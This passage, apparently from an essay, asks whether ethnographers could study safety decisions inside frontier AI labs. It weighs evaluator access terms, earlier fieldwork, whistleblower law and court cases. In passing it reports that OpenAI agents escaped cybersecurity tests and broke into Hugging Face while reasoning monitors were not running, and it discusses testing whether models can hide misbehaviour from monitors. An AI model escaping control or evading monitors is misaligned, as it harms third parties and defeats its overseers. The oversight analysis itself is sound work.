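Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to act, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's earlier pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Before the agreements, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had urged OpenAI to honour the pledge and give evaluators ongoing access. Koch objects more broadly that under a voluntary system a company shares what it wants to and hides the rest.

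OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

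Both sides may be describing the same access accurately. Transluce will see models and tests that few outsiders have seen, but it says its access is not employee-like. The critics are therefore right that the first phase does not fulfil the pledge, at least for Transluce. The broader assessment that Transluce expects in 2027 will make it easier to judge whether OpenAI is retreating from the pledge or moving towards it.

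Companies have several reasons to limit access. An evaluator in the office may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment, and could later take that knowledge to a competitor. Published details about a safeguard might help someone defeat it. Supervising visitors also takes time from security staff, engineers and lawyers. A company that volunteers may damage its reputation if evaluators find faults, a risk that competitors can avoid by admitting nobody.

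Restrictions on later employment could partly address the worry about competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be able to move directly to a competitor, whereas an evaluator could be required to wait. Some senior American bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee.

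Security is a good reason to keep a visitor away from a model's weights or training methods, but a weaker reason to make every conversation with an unlisted employee go through the company first. A narrower rule could forbid the evaluator to publish technical secrets but let them choose whom to talk to. OpenAI might reply that people reveal secrets by accident in conversation, and that it cannot check a remark it never hears about. Its attestation procedure covers the publication of such remarks, but it also gives the company a say over which remarks readers can use.

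### Evaluators and ethnographers

Even with complete access, an evaluator would do a different job from an ethnographer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. An ethnographer would study how people inside the company come to accept those claims.

OpenAI has claimed that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. An evaluator could test this by trying to make a model misbehave while hiding its intentions, then checking whether the monitors detected it. The result would not depend on what anybody at OpenAI believed. An ethnographer would ask who first made the claim, what evidence persuaded others, and whether someone's doubts disappeared between the first draft and the last, but she might never find out whether the claim was true.

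Staff may accept a true claim for poor reasons, perhaps because the person making it is senior, and they may accept a false one after careful work. An evaluator who confirms a claim therefore has not shown that the company's way of reaching it is reliable, and the same people might be wrong if they judge the next model in the same way.

The Hugging Face incident shows the difference. OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which the agents escaped. Investigators can establish that gap from records and recommend closing it. An ethnographer would ask how the gap came to seem acceptable, or whether anyone had noticed it. Somebody might have argued that the tests were already isolated, or that monitoring them would cost too much. Or one team may have designed the tests while another ran the monitors, and each assumed the other had thought about it. Each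 explanation calls for a different remedy, and extending the monitoring to those tests would not necessarily prevent the next oversight.

Evaluators study people to some extent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that how a company controls and uses a model can affect the danger as much as the model itself. This includes how the company responds to worrying behaviour, and an evaluator who examines that response has to learn what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

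An evaluator usually begins with a standard, such as whether somebody reviewed an alarm in time to prevent harm. An ethnographer would be just as interested in the alarms that staff reviewed promptly and dismissed. She would watch how a new employee learned which alarms colleagues considered routine, much as Breed's reporters learned their newspaper's policy. That knowledge might be sound, since experienced people recognise false alarms, or it might lead staff to treat a real warning as routine.

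Evaluators and ethnographers also use conversations differently. When an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitor misses a certain kind of behaviour, the evaluator can treat the remark as a lead and test the monitor. An ethnographer may treat the same remark as evidence in itself, and note whether the engineer would repeat it in front of a manager. Experiments on a model cannot confirm an engineer's claim that colleagues have stopped raising a particular objection.

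A lab gains different things from an evaluator and an ethnographer. METR's evaluator gave Anthropic a list of faults it could fix, and OpenAI says that the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and caused costly delays to its research. Finding such faults early is clearly worth giving an evaluator a desk and a laptop. An ethnographer might explain why the same kind of mistake keeps happening, but probably much later, and in an account that includes unflattering scenes from meetings. Labs' willingness to admit evaluators is therefore only weak evidence that they would admit someone to study their decisions.

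Once evaluators are inside a lab, they influence its safety decisions. They ask for data, question tests, negotiate over redactions and tell executives how much confidence a claim deserves. Staff may change the claim in response. An ethnographer at OpenAI in December 2026 would therefore have good reason to watch Transluce's team as closely as OpenAI's own staff.

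## Where access limits break the fieldwork standards

No frontier lab is known to have offered terms to an ethnographer. Besides the evaluators' terms, the best guide to what an ethnographer would face is the experience of researchers who tried to study other secretive organisations, some of whom never got inside.

### When the organisation refuses

Sherry Ortner wanted to watch Hollywood studios at work, but her essay *Access* (2010) describes how little access she got. She relied instead on interviews and on what she called interface ethnography, which meant going to events where a closed community meets the public, such as film festivals and screenings where directors answer questions. Independent film-makers were more welcoming, and her book *Not Hollywood* (2013) is about them.

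Being refused access therefore changed both what Ortner studied and how she studied it. If the largest AI companies turn a researcher down, she may still get into a start-up or a safety non-profit. She could write a good study of it, but readers would learn little about how a frontier lab decides to release a model. But many film people had much the same education and interests as an anthropologist and enjoyed talking to Ortner. Lab researchers may likewise be more willing to talk than their employers.

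Hugh Gusterson faced a firmer barrier when he studied the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California for *Nuclear Rites* (1996). Scientists there designed nuclear weapons in areas he could not enter without a security clearance. He moved to the town, got to know weapons scientists at church and in their homes, and interviewed them at length. He learned how people grew comfortable with the work and how secrecy affected their private lives, but he could not sit in on weapon design meetings.

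Similar fieldwork around an AI lab could last for years without anyone's permission. It might explain how staff come to think of a risk as acceptable, but the observer would not be present when they decide that a particular model is ready.

### The labs' case for secrecy

The labs' worry that evaluators could leak secrets applies to ethnographers too. The worry includes what Charnock and colleagues call tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach security problems or understand the weaknesses of existing systems. An ethnographer is arguably a greater risk here than an evaluator, because her job is to record what people know but have never written down.

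A lab could also argue that its staff need to be able to voice suspicions that may prove wrong. An engineer who half suspects a fault may mention it more readily if the remark cannot appear in a book three years later. An observer who made people cautious about speaking in safety meetings could do harm even if nothing leaked.

These are good reasons to restrict technical detail and delay publication, but poor reasons to control a researcher's conclusions. Other industries protect secrets while leaving the outsiders who see them free to reach unwelcome conclusions. In American patent cases, the other side's experts read a company's source code on secured computers and cannot take copies away. When one company plans to buy another, the two sides share their most sensitive figures in "clean rooms", where someone logs every visit and nobody may remove material.

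Judging by the evaluators' terms of access, an ethnographer in a frontier lab today could not fully meet any of the seven fieldwork standards. They could partly meet four and would fail the other three, though a contract could fix some of these problems.

| Standard | In a frontier lab today | What a contract could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Bends | The end date | Few serious disputes to see; closeness to the host |
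| Presence at unplanned events | Fails | Office hours, escorts and late notice | Private calls; meetings with lawyers |
| Free choice of whom to watch | Fails | Lists of approved staff | People who answer questions but volunteer nothing |
| Notes the observer keeps | Bends | Who holds the notes and who screens them | Courts that order their release |
| Protection of informants | Fails | Formal punishment for agreed conversations | Small teams, fear and narrow legal protection |
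| Freedom to publish | Bends | Vetoes and late withdrawal | The need for another invitation |
| Comparison between sites | Bends | Bans on working at a second lab or sharing notes | Labs that refuse |

### Length of stay

How long an observer needs to stay depends on how often something worth observing happens. Suppose a lab releases one model or major update a month, and each release has a one-in-five chance of causing a serious dispute, independent of the others. If *q* is the chance of a dispute over any one release and *n* is the number of releases during the stay, the chance of no disputes is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

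Both rates are invented, but the release rate is easy to replace with a real one because labs announce their releases. For example, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year. The table compares the invented release rate with OpenAI's and keeps the invented one-in-five chance of a dispute.

| Length of stay | One release a month | Five releases a year |
|---|---|---|
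| Six weeks | 28% | 13% |
| Four months | 59% | 31% |
| One year | 93% | 67% |
| Two years | 99.5% | 89% |

Transluce's visit to OpenAI is planned to last six weeks, and Apollo Research's four months. On these figures, an ethnographer who stayed six weeks would probably see no serious dispute. The count of five leaves out OpenAI's other models, so an observer who could follow every launch would do better than the right-hand column suggests. She should count the announcements for the products she expects to follow.

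One dispute is also too few to reveal a habit. The chance of seeing at least three disputes in a year is 44 per cent with monthly releases and only 6 per cent with five releases a year. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that disputes are independent. If one dispute tends to start another, they will come in clusters, and a visitor could easily spend her whole stay in a long quiet stretch between them.

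A researcher who followed the smaller decisions behind a launch would have many more cases. A six-week stay would then be useful for studying routine testing, but still not for learning how the company behaves when people strongly disagree.

Secrecy doesn't require a visit to be short, and a lab that trusted a researcher for four months could agree to twelve. The more familiar objection is that a long stay brings the observer too close to her hosts, but a short stay may not prevent this. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim reported that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside the Fed. One person told him they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks on the job.

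METR's evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic. If closeness can develop that fast, an ethnographer whose stay was cut to a few weeks would miss most of the disputes without becoming independent. The rotation and outside review that Charnock and colleagues suggest for evaluators might help, but they would not remove the fear of contradicting superiors that Beim also found.

### Presence at unplanned events

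Inspectors in other secretive places usually know in advance what they will see. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in declared nuclear facilities, and the state may send someone to accompany them. The European Central Bank sets the scope, timetable and resources of an on-site inspection beforehand. Both arrangements work well for checking known material or accounts, but poorly for observing an argument that nobody expected.

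An argument over a launch might begin in a chat channel at ten at night and end by breakfast. A visitor with a daytime pass and an escort would hear about it the next morning, so she would be an interviewer rather than an observer for that event. If she misses half of the disputes this way, *q* in the formula falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and her chance of seeing at least one dispute in a year of monthly releases falls from 93 to 72 per cent.

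A contract could give the ethnographer a pass that works at all hours, access to the channels where staff discuss a launch, and a call whenever the company forms an incident team. The two sides should agree these terms before anything goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators already inside a lab could investigate an incident sooner, because they would know the systems and have settled the legal terms. An ethnographer has even more to gain from being there early, since the investigators who reached OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in could recover the agents' messages but not the staff's first conversations about them.

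No contract would give an ethnographer access to every meeting. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers join the discussion, and American law generally keeps confidential legal advice out of court. An outsider's presence can end that protection, so the lawyers would have good reason to ask her to leave, and she would miss some of the most important meetings.

### Free choice of whom to watch

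The closest precedent for long observation of a technology company's research comes from Meta. In 2020, Meta's researchers and a group of outside academics began studying how Facebook and Instagram affected the American election, and Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed their work. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with Wagner about "Independence by permission", his report in *Science*. Wagner spent more than 500 hours observing 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings. He also conducted 41 interviews with people on the project and read its emails, drafts and governing documents.

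Few outsiders have watched a technology company's staff for so long. But Wagner describes meetings between Meta's researchers and the academics, and some that the academics held among themselves. He does not mention sitting in on meetings of Meta's staff alone. He was therefore better placed to judge how the company treated its partners than to learn how it decided what to tell them.

Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. In one incident that fits this description, the academics on one paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another team on the project was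 using a different kind of network data.

Wagner could not tell whether the researcher had held back or the two had misunderstood each other. He saw no similar reticence about methods, on which Meta's staff freely gave advice. The academics could ask only for things they knew existed. An ethnographer at OpenAI who, like Apollo's team, could speak freely only to approved staff would have the same problem. Someone who was not on the approved list might mention such a thing over lunch, without realising that the ethnographer didn't know about it.

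A host can limit what a visitor learns as much by choosing which records they see as by choosing which people they meet. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited METR and Redwood Research's audit of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had given the auditors information, but auditors who work from what a company selects cannot easily judge what else exists.

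If a lab gave an ethnographer employee-like access, her job might most resemble that of a programme manager who follows a launch from the first tests to the announcement. Such a manager attends many meetings and reads many messages but has little need for the model's weights or training code. With the same permissions, the researcher would have a wide choice of people to observe but no access to much of what a thief would want.

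### Notes the observer keeps

Labs can control what leaves the building by issuing company devices, having lawyers review a visitor's notes, or placing the notes in escrow, where a third party holds them under agreed conditions. These measures inconvenience an evaluator, whose main evidence is usually a test that someone else could repeat. They would do more damage to an ethnographer's work, which relies on her notes. If she writes them on a company laptop, the lab may be able to read them and learn who said what.

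Researchers who use confidential health and statistical records have a better arrangement. They work inside trusted research environments, where staff screen material before it leaves. A lab and an ethnographer could agree on an independent screener, perhaps a lawyer with technical advice who owed confidentiality to both. The screener would look for model details and security flaws and would never tell the company who had spoken. Withheld passages could go into escrow so that a later reviewer could check whether they contained real secrets.

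The separation would never be perfect. A remark such as "the monitor misses half of these" reveals a security flaw and is also evidence of what the speaker's colleagues had learned to tolerate. The ethnographer might have to write only that an engineer described a serious gap, and leave out what the gap was. Readers could still learn who had listened to the engineer and whether the launch date moved.

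A court can order an ethnographer to hand over her notes even if they are held in escrow. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who receives a legal demand should notify the developer and seek confidential treatment where possible, which protects the company's secrets. The ethnographer would need a similar commitment for her informants. She should also leave their names out of the notes from the start, because the commitment may not prevent disclosure.

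### Protection of informants

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each side has said. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager.

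OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work requires. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

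The three give different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak says the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR, and adds, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

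Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot describe without revealing more confidential information or risking a lawsuit. The link to METR is based on Korbak's account of a conversation. One of the trio's fears was that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

This uncertainty is a problem for an ethnographer whoever is right, because she has to explain the risks before anyone agrees to take part. But a man whose job included talking to outside investigators says he lost that job over how he talked to them, and the company has published no account of what he did wrong. An employee could reasonably conclude that even an authorised conversation was dangerous. Those who still talked might be unusually brave, unusually angry or about to resign, which would make them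 a poor sample of the staff.

California law gives informants only limited protection. SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain safety employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to researchers, outside evaluators or journalists.

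The law also sets a high bar for danger, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack and that state senator Scott Wiener considers this omission a mistake.

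Within those limits the protection is substantial. If an employee can show that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee, not only safety staff, can tell the government about a suspected breach of the law, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

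The Institute for Law & AI also finds large gaps. Neither evaluation providers nor contractors, who often do safety testing, are protected from retaliation. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly summary of its amendments. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, although an employee who sues may win damages.

The law would not protect most of what an ethnographer wants to hear, even if it listed her as a recipient. It is not illegal to interpret a vague threshold generously or to give up on an objection that failed last time. An informant who described such things would have only the protection the company chose to give.

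Federal whistleblower protection was still only a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urged Congress to expand it (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). They recall that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The case suggests that publicity can work where the law is weak, but an anonymous informant cannot use it.

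A contract could partly protect the ethnographer's informants. The lab could promise not to ask her for names, not to search its systems to identify them, and not to punish anyone for a conversation within the agreed rules. It could also agree to pay a stated sum if it broke these promises. But staff would still notice who had lunch with her, pseudonyms would still work poorly in a small team, and nobody could easily prove that a lost promotion was a punishment.

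### Freedom to publish

Researchers who are free to publish may still depend on the company for their material. Wagner assessed the Meta project for both the academics' freedom and their dependence on Meta. The academics took no money from Meta, hired their own public relations team and had the final say on research design and interpretation. But Meta paid for the study, kept the raw data on individual users and could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also would not let them invent new features to test, so they could only vary what Facebook already did.

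Meta's influence over the order of the work was harder to judge. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the first four papers to find the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. That order would suit a company accused of dividing the country. However, the papers reported experiments, which were quicker to analyse and more attractive to leading journals, and the academics had their own reasons to agree.

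Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model, since the academics were independent only because Meta allowed it. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner's evidence supports much of this claim, but not that their independence was full.

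Wagner's position is encouraging for an ethnographer because he watched for three years and then published an unwelcome verdict in a leading journal. But the permission did not last. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* points out that no such partnership existed for the 2024 election. Even without a veto over a critical report, a company can limit later scrutiny by declining to host the next researcher.

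Kate Klonick, a law professor, had access more relevant to how a company makes decisions than Wagner did, since Wagner studied a research partnership. Facebook let Klonick follow the staff who were creating its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of the company's rulings on what users may post. Her article *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020) describes how they designed it and what they disagreed about.

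Facebook had an unusual reason to be open, because the board would be useless unless the public believed it was independent, and an outside scholar's account could help with that. A frontier lab that wants people to trust its release process has a similar interest. But it would probably rather show an ethnographer a new committee drafting its rules than an established one applying its rules two days before a launch. An ethnographer who accepts access to the drafting should try to get access to those pre-launch decisions written into the same contract.

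That contract would need to exclude exit clauses. Charnock and colleagues mention that such a clause could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. This might persuade a nervous company to try an evaluation, but in an ethnography it would let the company veto publication once it knew exactly what the researcher had seen. A fixed period for the company to correct facts and identify secrets would serve the clause's legitimate purpose.

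A host can also influence how readers interpret a study without changing its text. A contract can settle who speaks first, but not what the company says afterwards. Meta wanted to release a statement by its executive Nick Clegg before the election papers appeared. The two lead academics objected, and Meta waited. When the statement came out, Wagner thought some of its claims went beyond the evidence.

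Someone also has to pay for a year of fieldwork. Farrell (2026) argues in *How should social science think about AI?* that American social science is becoming dependent on AI companies because the federal government has cut its funding while OpenAI and Anthropic promise large sums. He and his co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that the companies "are more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". The conflict of interest would be much sharper if a company funded a study of its own meetings than if it funded research on how AI affects employment.

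The Meta academics took the obvious step of refusing the host's money, but Wagner warns that many capable researchers could not afford to do the same, especially outside the United States. An ethnographer who took no money from a lab would need a university or foundation to fund her fieldwork and the years of writing that followed. If only a few wealthy institutions could do that, fewer ethnographers would be able to apply for access to the labs.

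### Comparison between sites

Some measures that reassure one lab would prevent a researcher from visiting another. For example, a cooling-off period like the one proposed for evaluators could keep an ethnographer out of a second lab for a year or more. By then, the first lab might have rewritten its rules and replaced half the staff she knew.

Two researchers could each visit a different lab at the same time, with the same questions. They would take separate notes and compare only what both companies' screeners had cleared. This would protect technical secrets, but the cleared notes might omit the details that explained a difference between the labs. The researchers would also need to agree beforehand on what counted as a serious dispute, because otherwise one might report a quarrel where the other would see an ordinary discussion.

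METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a lab will sometimes admit an organisation that its competitor has also admitted. But METR sent evaluators to answer particular technical questions, and has avoided inviting comparisons between companies. An ethnographic team would want to make those comparisons openly. A lab that expected to look worse would have a strong reason to refuse, and a study of only the labs that agreed might make the whole industry look better than it is.

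Government could make it less voluntary for labs to admit outsiders. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on 4 December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills under discussion in Congress would also create a federal regulator to organise evaluations of advanced models. Auditors who entered every lab under the same rules could compare companies in ways that researchers admitted by invitation cannot. But the reported order concerns safety audits, and a company that has just admitted a compulsory auditor may be unwilling to admit a sociologist as well.

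## What can be reconstructed from outside

A researcher whom every frontier lab turns away could still try to reconstruct a past decision from the records it left. The sociologist Diane Vaughan did this for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. She started after the accident and observed none of the decisions, yet she explained in detail how engineers had come to accept the fault that destroyed the shuttle. If someone could do the same for the release of an AI model, there would be much less need for an observer inside a lab.

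### How Vaughan studied the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed. A presidential commission learned that engineers at the company that built the boosters had objected the night before to launching in cold weather, and that O-rings had been coming back from flights damaged for years. The commission's report suggested that NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had knowingly broken rules and taken a risk.

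In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and that NASA seemed at first to be one. Her evidence included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, 2,500 pages of testimony from public hearings and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of the interviewees had never testified in public. She used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch, and she interviewed many of the people involved, some of them repeatedly.

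In the thirteenth month, she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed all three. The Commission had misread other evidence too, often because its members did not know how NASA used certain terms.

| Evidence | The Commission's reading | What Vaughan found |
|---|---|---|
| The words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters | Officials were gambling with a known danger | Engineers used the phrase for all shuttle parts, to show that they had followed the safety procedure |
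| A manager "waived" a constraint on launching before several flights | He ignored a rule that should have stopped them | A waiver was a signed exception that followed an extra review |
| A technician's memo of 1977 | It called the booster design unacceptable | It called making no change unacceptable, and listed possible changes |
| An engineer's 1985 warning of "catastrophe" | It was an alarm that managers ignored | "Catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 other parts |

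Vaughan then reconstructed in chronological order the decisions made about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. For each decision, she used signatures and memos to identify who had taken part, and compared their later testimony with what they had written at the time. She had first sorted the interviews by topic, but stopped because this separated people's remarks from the events they were explaining.

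The chronology showed the same five steps repeated over many launches. Engineers found damage to the O-rings, treated it as a possible sign of danger, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The first such decision set a numerical standard, which became a precedent after the next flight succeeded. Over the years, engineers accepted more and more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people inside an organisation gradually come to see as normal what would alarm an outsider.

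Managers and engineers had mostly made these judgements together. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the charts that justified earlier launches. Senior reviewers had little chance of noticing the trend, because thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake by people who were following the rules.

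Vaughan accepts that engineers objected on the night before the Challenger launch. She reconstructed that night's teleconference by interviewing all 34 participants, who were at three sites. The Commission had called only seven of the 15 working engineers to testify, and all seven had opposed the launch. When Vaughan sent her draft to participants, some were shocked to learn what had happened at the other sites, because nobody had ever brought them all together to discuss it. An ethnographer in one of the three rooms wouldn't have known what was happening in the other two either.

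Roger Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, complained to Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because looking for patterns across nine years tends to make any one person's choice seem less important. But later events tested Vaughan's explanation, which happens to few historical studies, and it held up. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, warned in 1996 that the same conditions had returned at NASA. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up, and the investigators' findings echoed those about Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

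### Whether a frontier lab leaves a comparable archive

Vaughan's study depended on NASA's habit of writing things down. At each of the four levels of pre-launch review, everyone who took part signed the documents. The study also depended on the Commission, which could demand every document about the boosters and compel testimony, and which left its evidence in the National Archives. The president had given the Commission three months, so its members searched the files by keyword. Vaughan had far longer to read them, since her book took ten years.

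A frontier lab probably produces more material than NASA did, including chat messages, successive drafts and logs of every test. Anthropic's policy requires something like NASA's review file, because its executives must send the board their decision on a Risk Report along with colleagues' comments.

Outsiders can already use published documents to do a little of what Vaughan did. Examples include the documents in which Anthropic interpreted and then reworded its threshold for new weapons. By comparing such documents for every release by several companies, outsiders might find a standard that had moved a little each time. But system cards are closer to the two pages that reached NASA's top reviewers than to the day-long arguments at lower levels, and AI companies keep their equivalent arguments internal.

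The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies and doesn't oblige a private company to open its files. Somebody with legal power has to demand them, and even that may yield little. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, says the company produced public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the complaint is accurate, a state government with subpoena powers had obtained no internal messages and had much less to work with than a sociologist visiting the National Archives.

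### Testimony about a safety review

Court cases can expose records that a company would not release voluntarily. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. Jurors heard about emails, text messages and the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

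At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Sam Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, said in a deposition that Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department told him OpenAI's internal safety board did not need to review the model before its launch in India.

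This is the sort of decision an ethnographer would want to understand, and McCauley gave her account under oath. But she was recalling events more than two years later, and she had lost confidence in Altman. An expert witness on non-profit organisations testified that a board could not accept such conduct, but he assumed that Molo's version was true, so his evidence adds nothing about what happened.

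It isn't clear how many incidents there were. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* refers to the deployment of GPT-4 in India, and calls it one of the red flags that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are different models. Witnesses or reporters may have merged two events, or described a single event using an imprecise model name.

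The lawyers decided which evidence the jury heard. Musk's side used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack his credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Former technology chief Mira Murati, for instance, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). OpenAI also played recordings of Murati and McCauley, but to show that its leaders had believed they needed huge outside investment (The American Bazaar, 2026). The judge also limited the evidence, warning lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

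A few documents could settle much of the dispute about the review. The legal department's messages would show what advice it gave, and the safety board's files would show which models it had reviewed and when. Neither would show whether staff regarded the review as a real chance to stop a launch or as a formality that a small update could skip, and no one at the trial had reason to ask. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, but the verdict concerned the company's mission and didn't establish which account of the safety review was right.

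California's case is closer to the subject but has barely begun. Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, and a search in early December found no later step. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants the court to declare OpenAI's practices a public nuisance, order the company to change them and make it give up profits from them. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

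The complaint resembles the Commission's first explanation of Challenger. It calls the break-in entirely foreseeable, says that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. All of this may be true, but so far it is one side's allegation. If the internal files ever come out, Vaughan's experience suggests asking whether OpenAI's staff would have recognised their actions as a breach of policy at the time. The files may never become public, since the two sides could settle or the court could seal the most sensitive material.

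### An employee's memories of Anthropic

Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in its early days, and his memoir covers events from October 2022 to May 2023. He gives the gist of conversations instead of the exact words, and has changed some personal details. He describes himself as one person in a junior role, and warns readers that the memoir isn't a description of what Anthropic is like.

Vendrov says he had been told he could help set the strategy for using Anthropic's models beneficially, but by November he had concluded that others had already made most of the decisions. He also thought Anthropic was pursuing what he calls boring uses, such as automating customer support, to pay for bigger models and more research. He had doubts about the company's alignment research too, but told himself to be more open-minded. In December he still felt the work was not what mattered, and added, "I can't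 win any of the arguments."

Memoir has an advantage over observation in recording private doubts. Vendrov's memoir shows that a person can lose every argument and remain unconvinced. An observer in the office might have seen a new employee raise objections, hear the replies and go back to work, and could easily have recorded that he was persuaded. He may not have told a visitor invited by his managers that he still disagreed.

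But a reader can't tell from the passage whether the strategy was settled. His managers may have thought it was still open and disagreed with him. Messages from his recruitment would show what Anthropic had promised, and planning documents from that autumn would show when it chose its first customers. Former colleagues could also say whether they remember the strategy as fixed, and Vendrov hopes they will write their own accounts.

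Vendrov says he favoured emotionally intense moments because he remembers them more clearly and because describing them does not go against the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. This leaves a large gap for anyone studying safety decisions, because such agreements usually protect test results, launch plans and disagreements about a particular model, and many of the meetings about these are dull.

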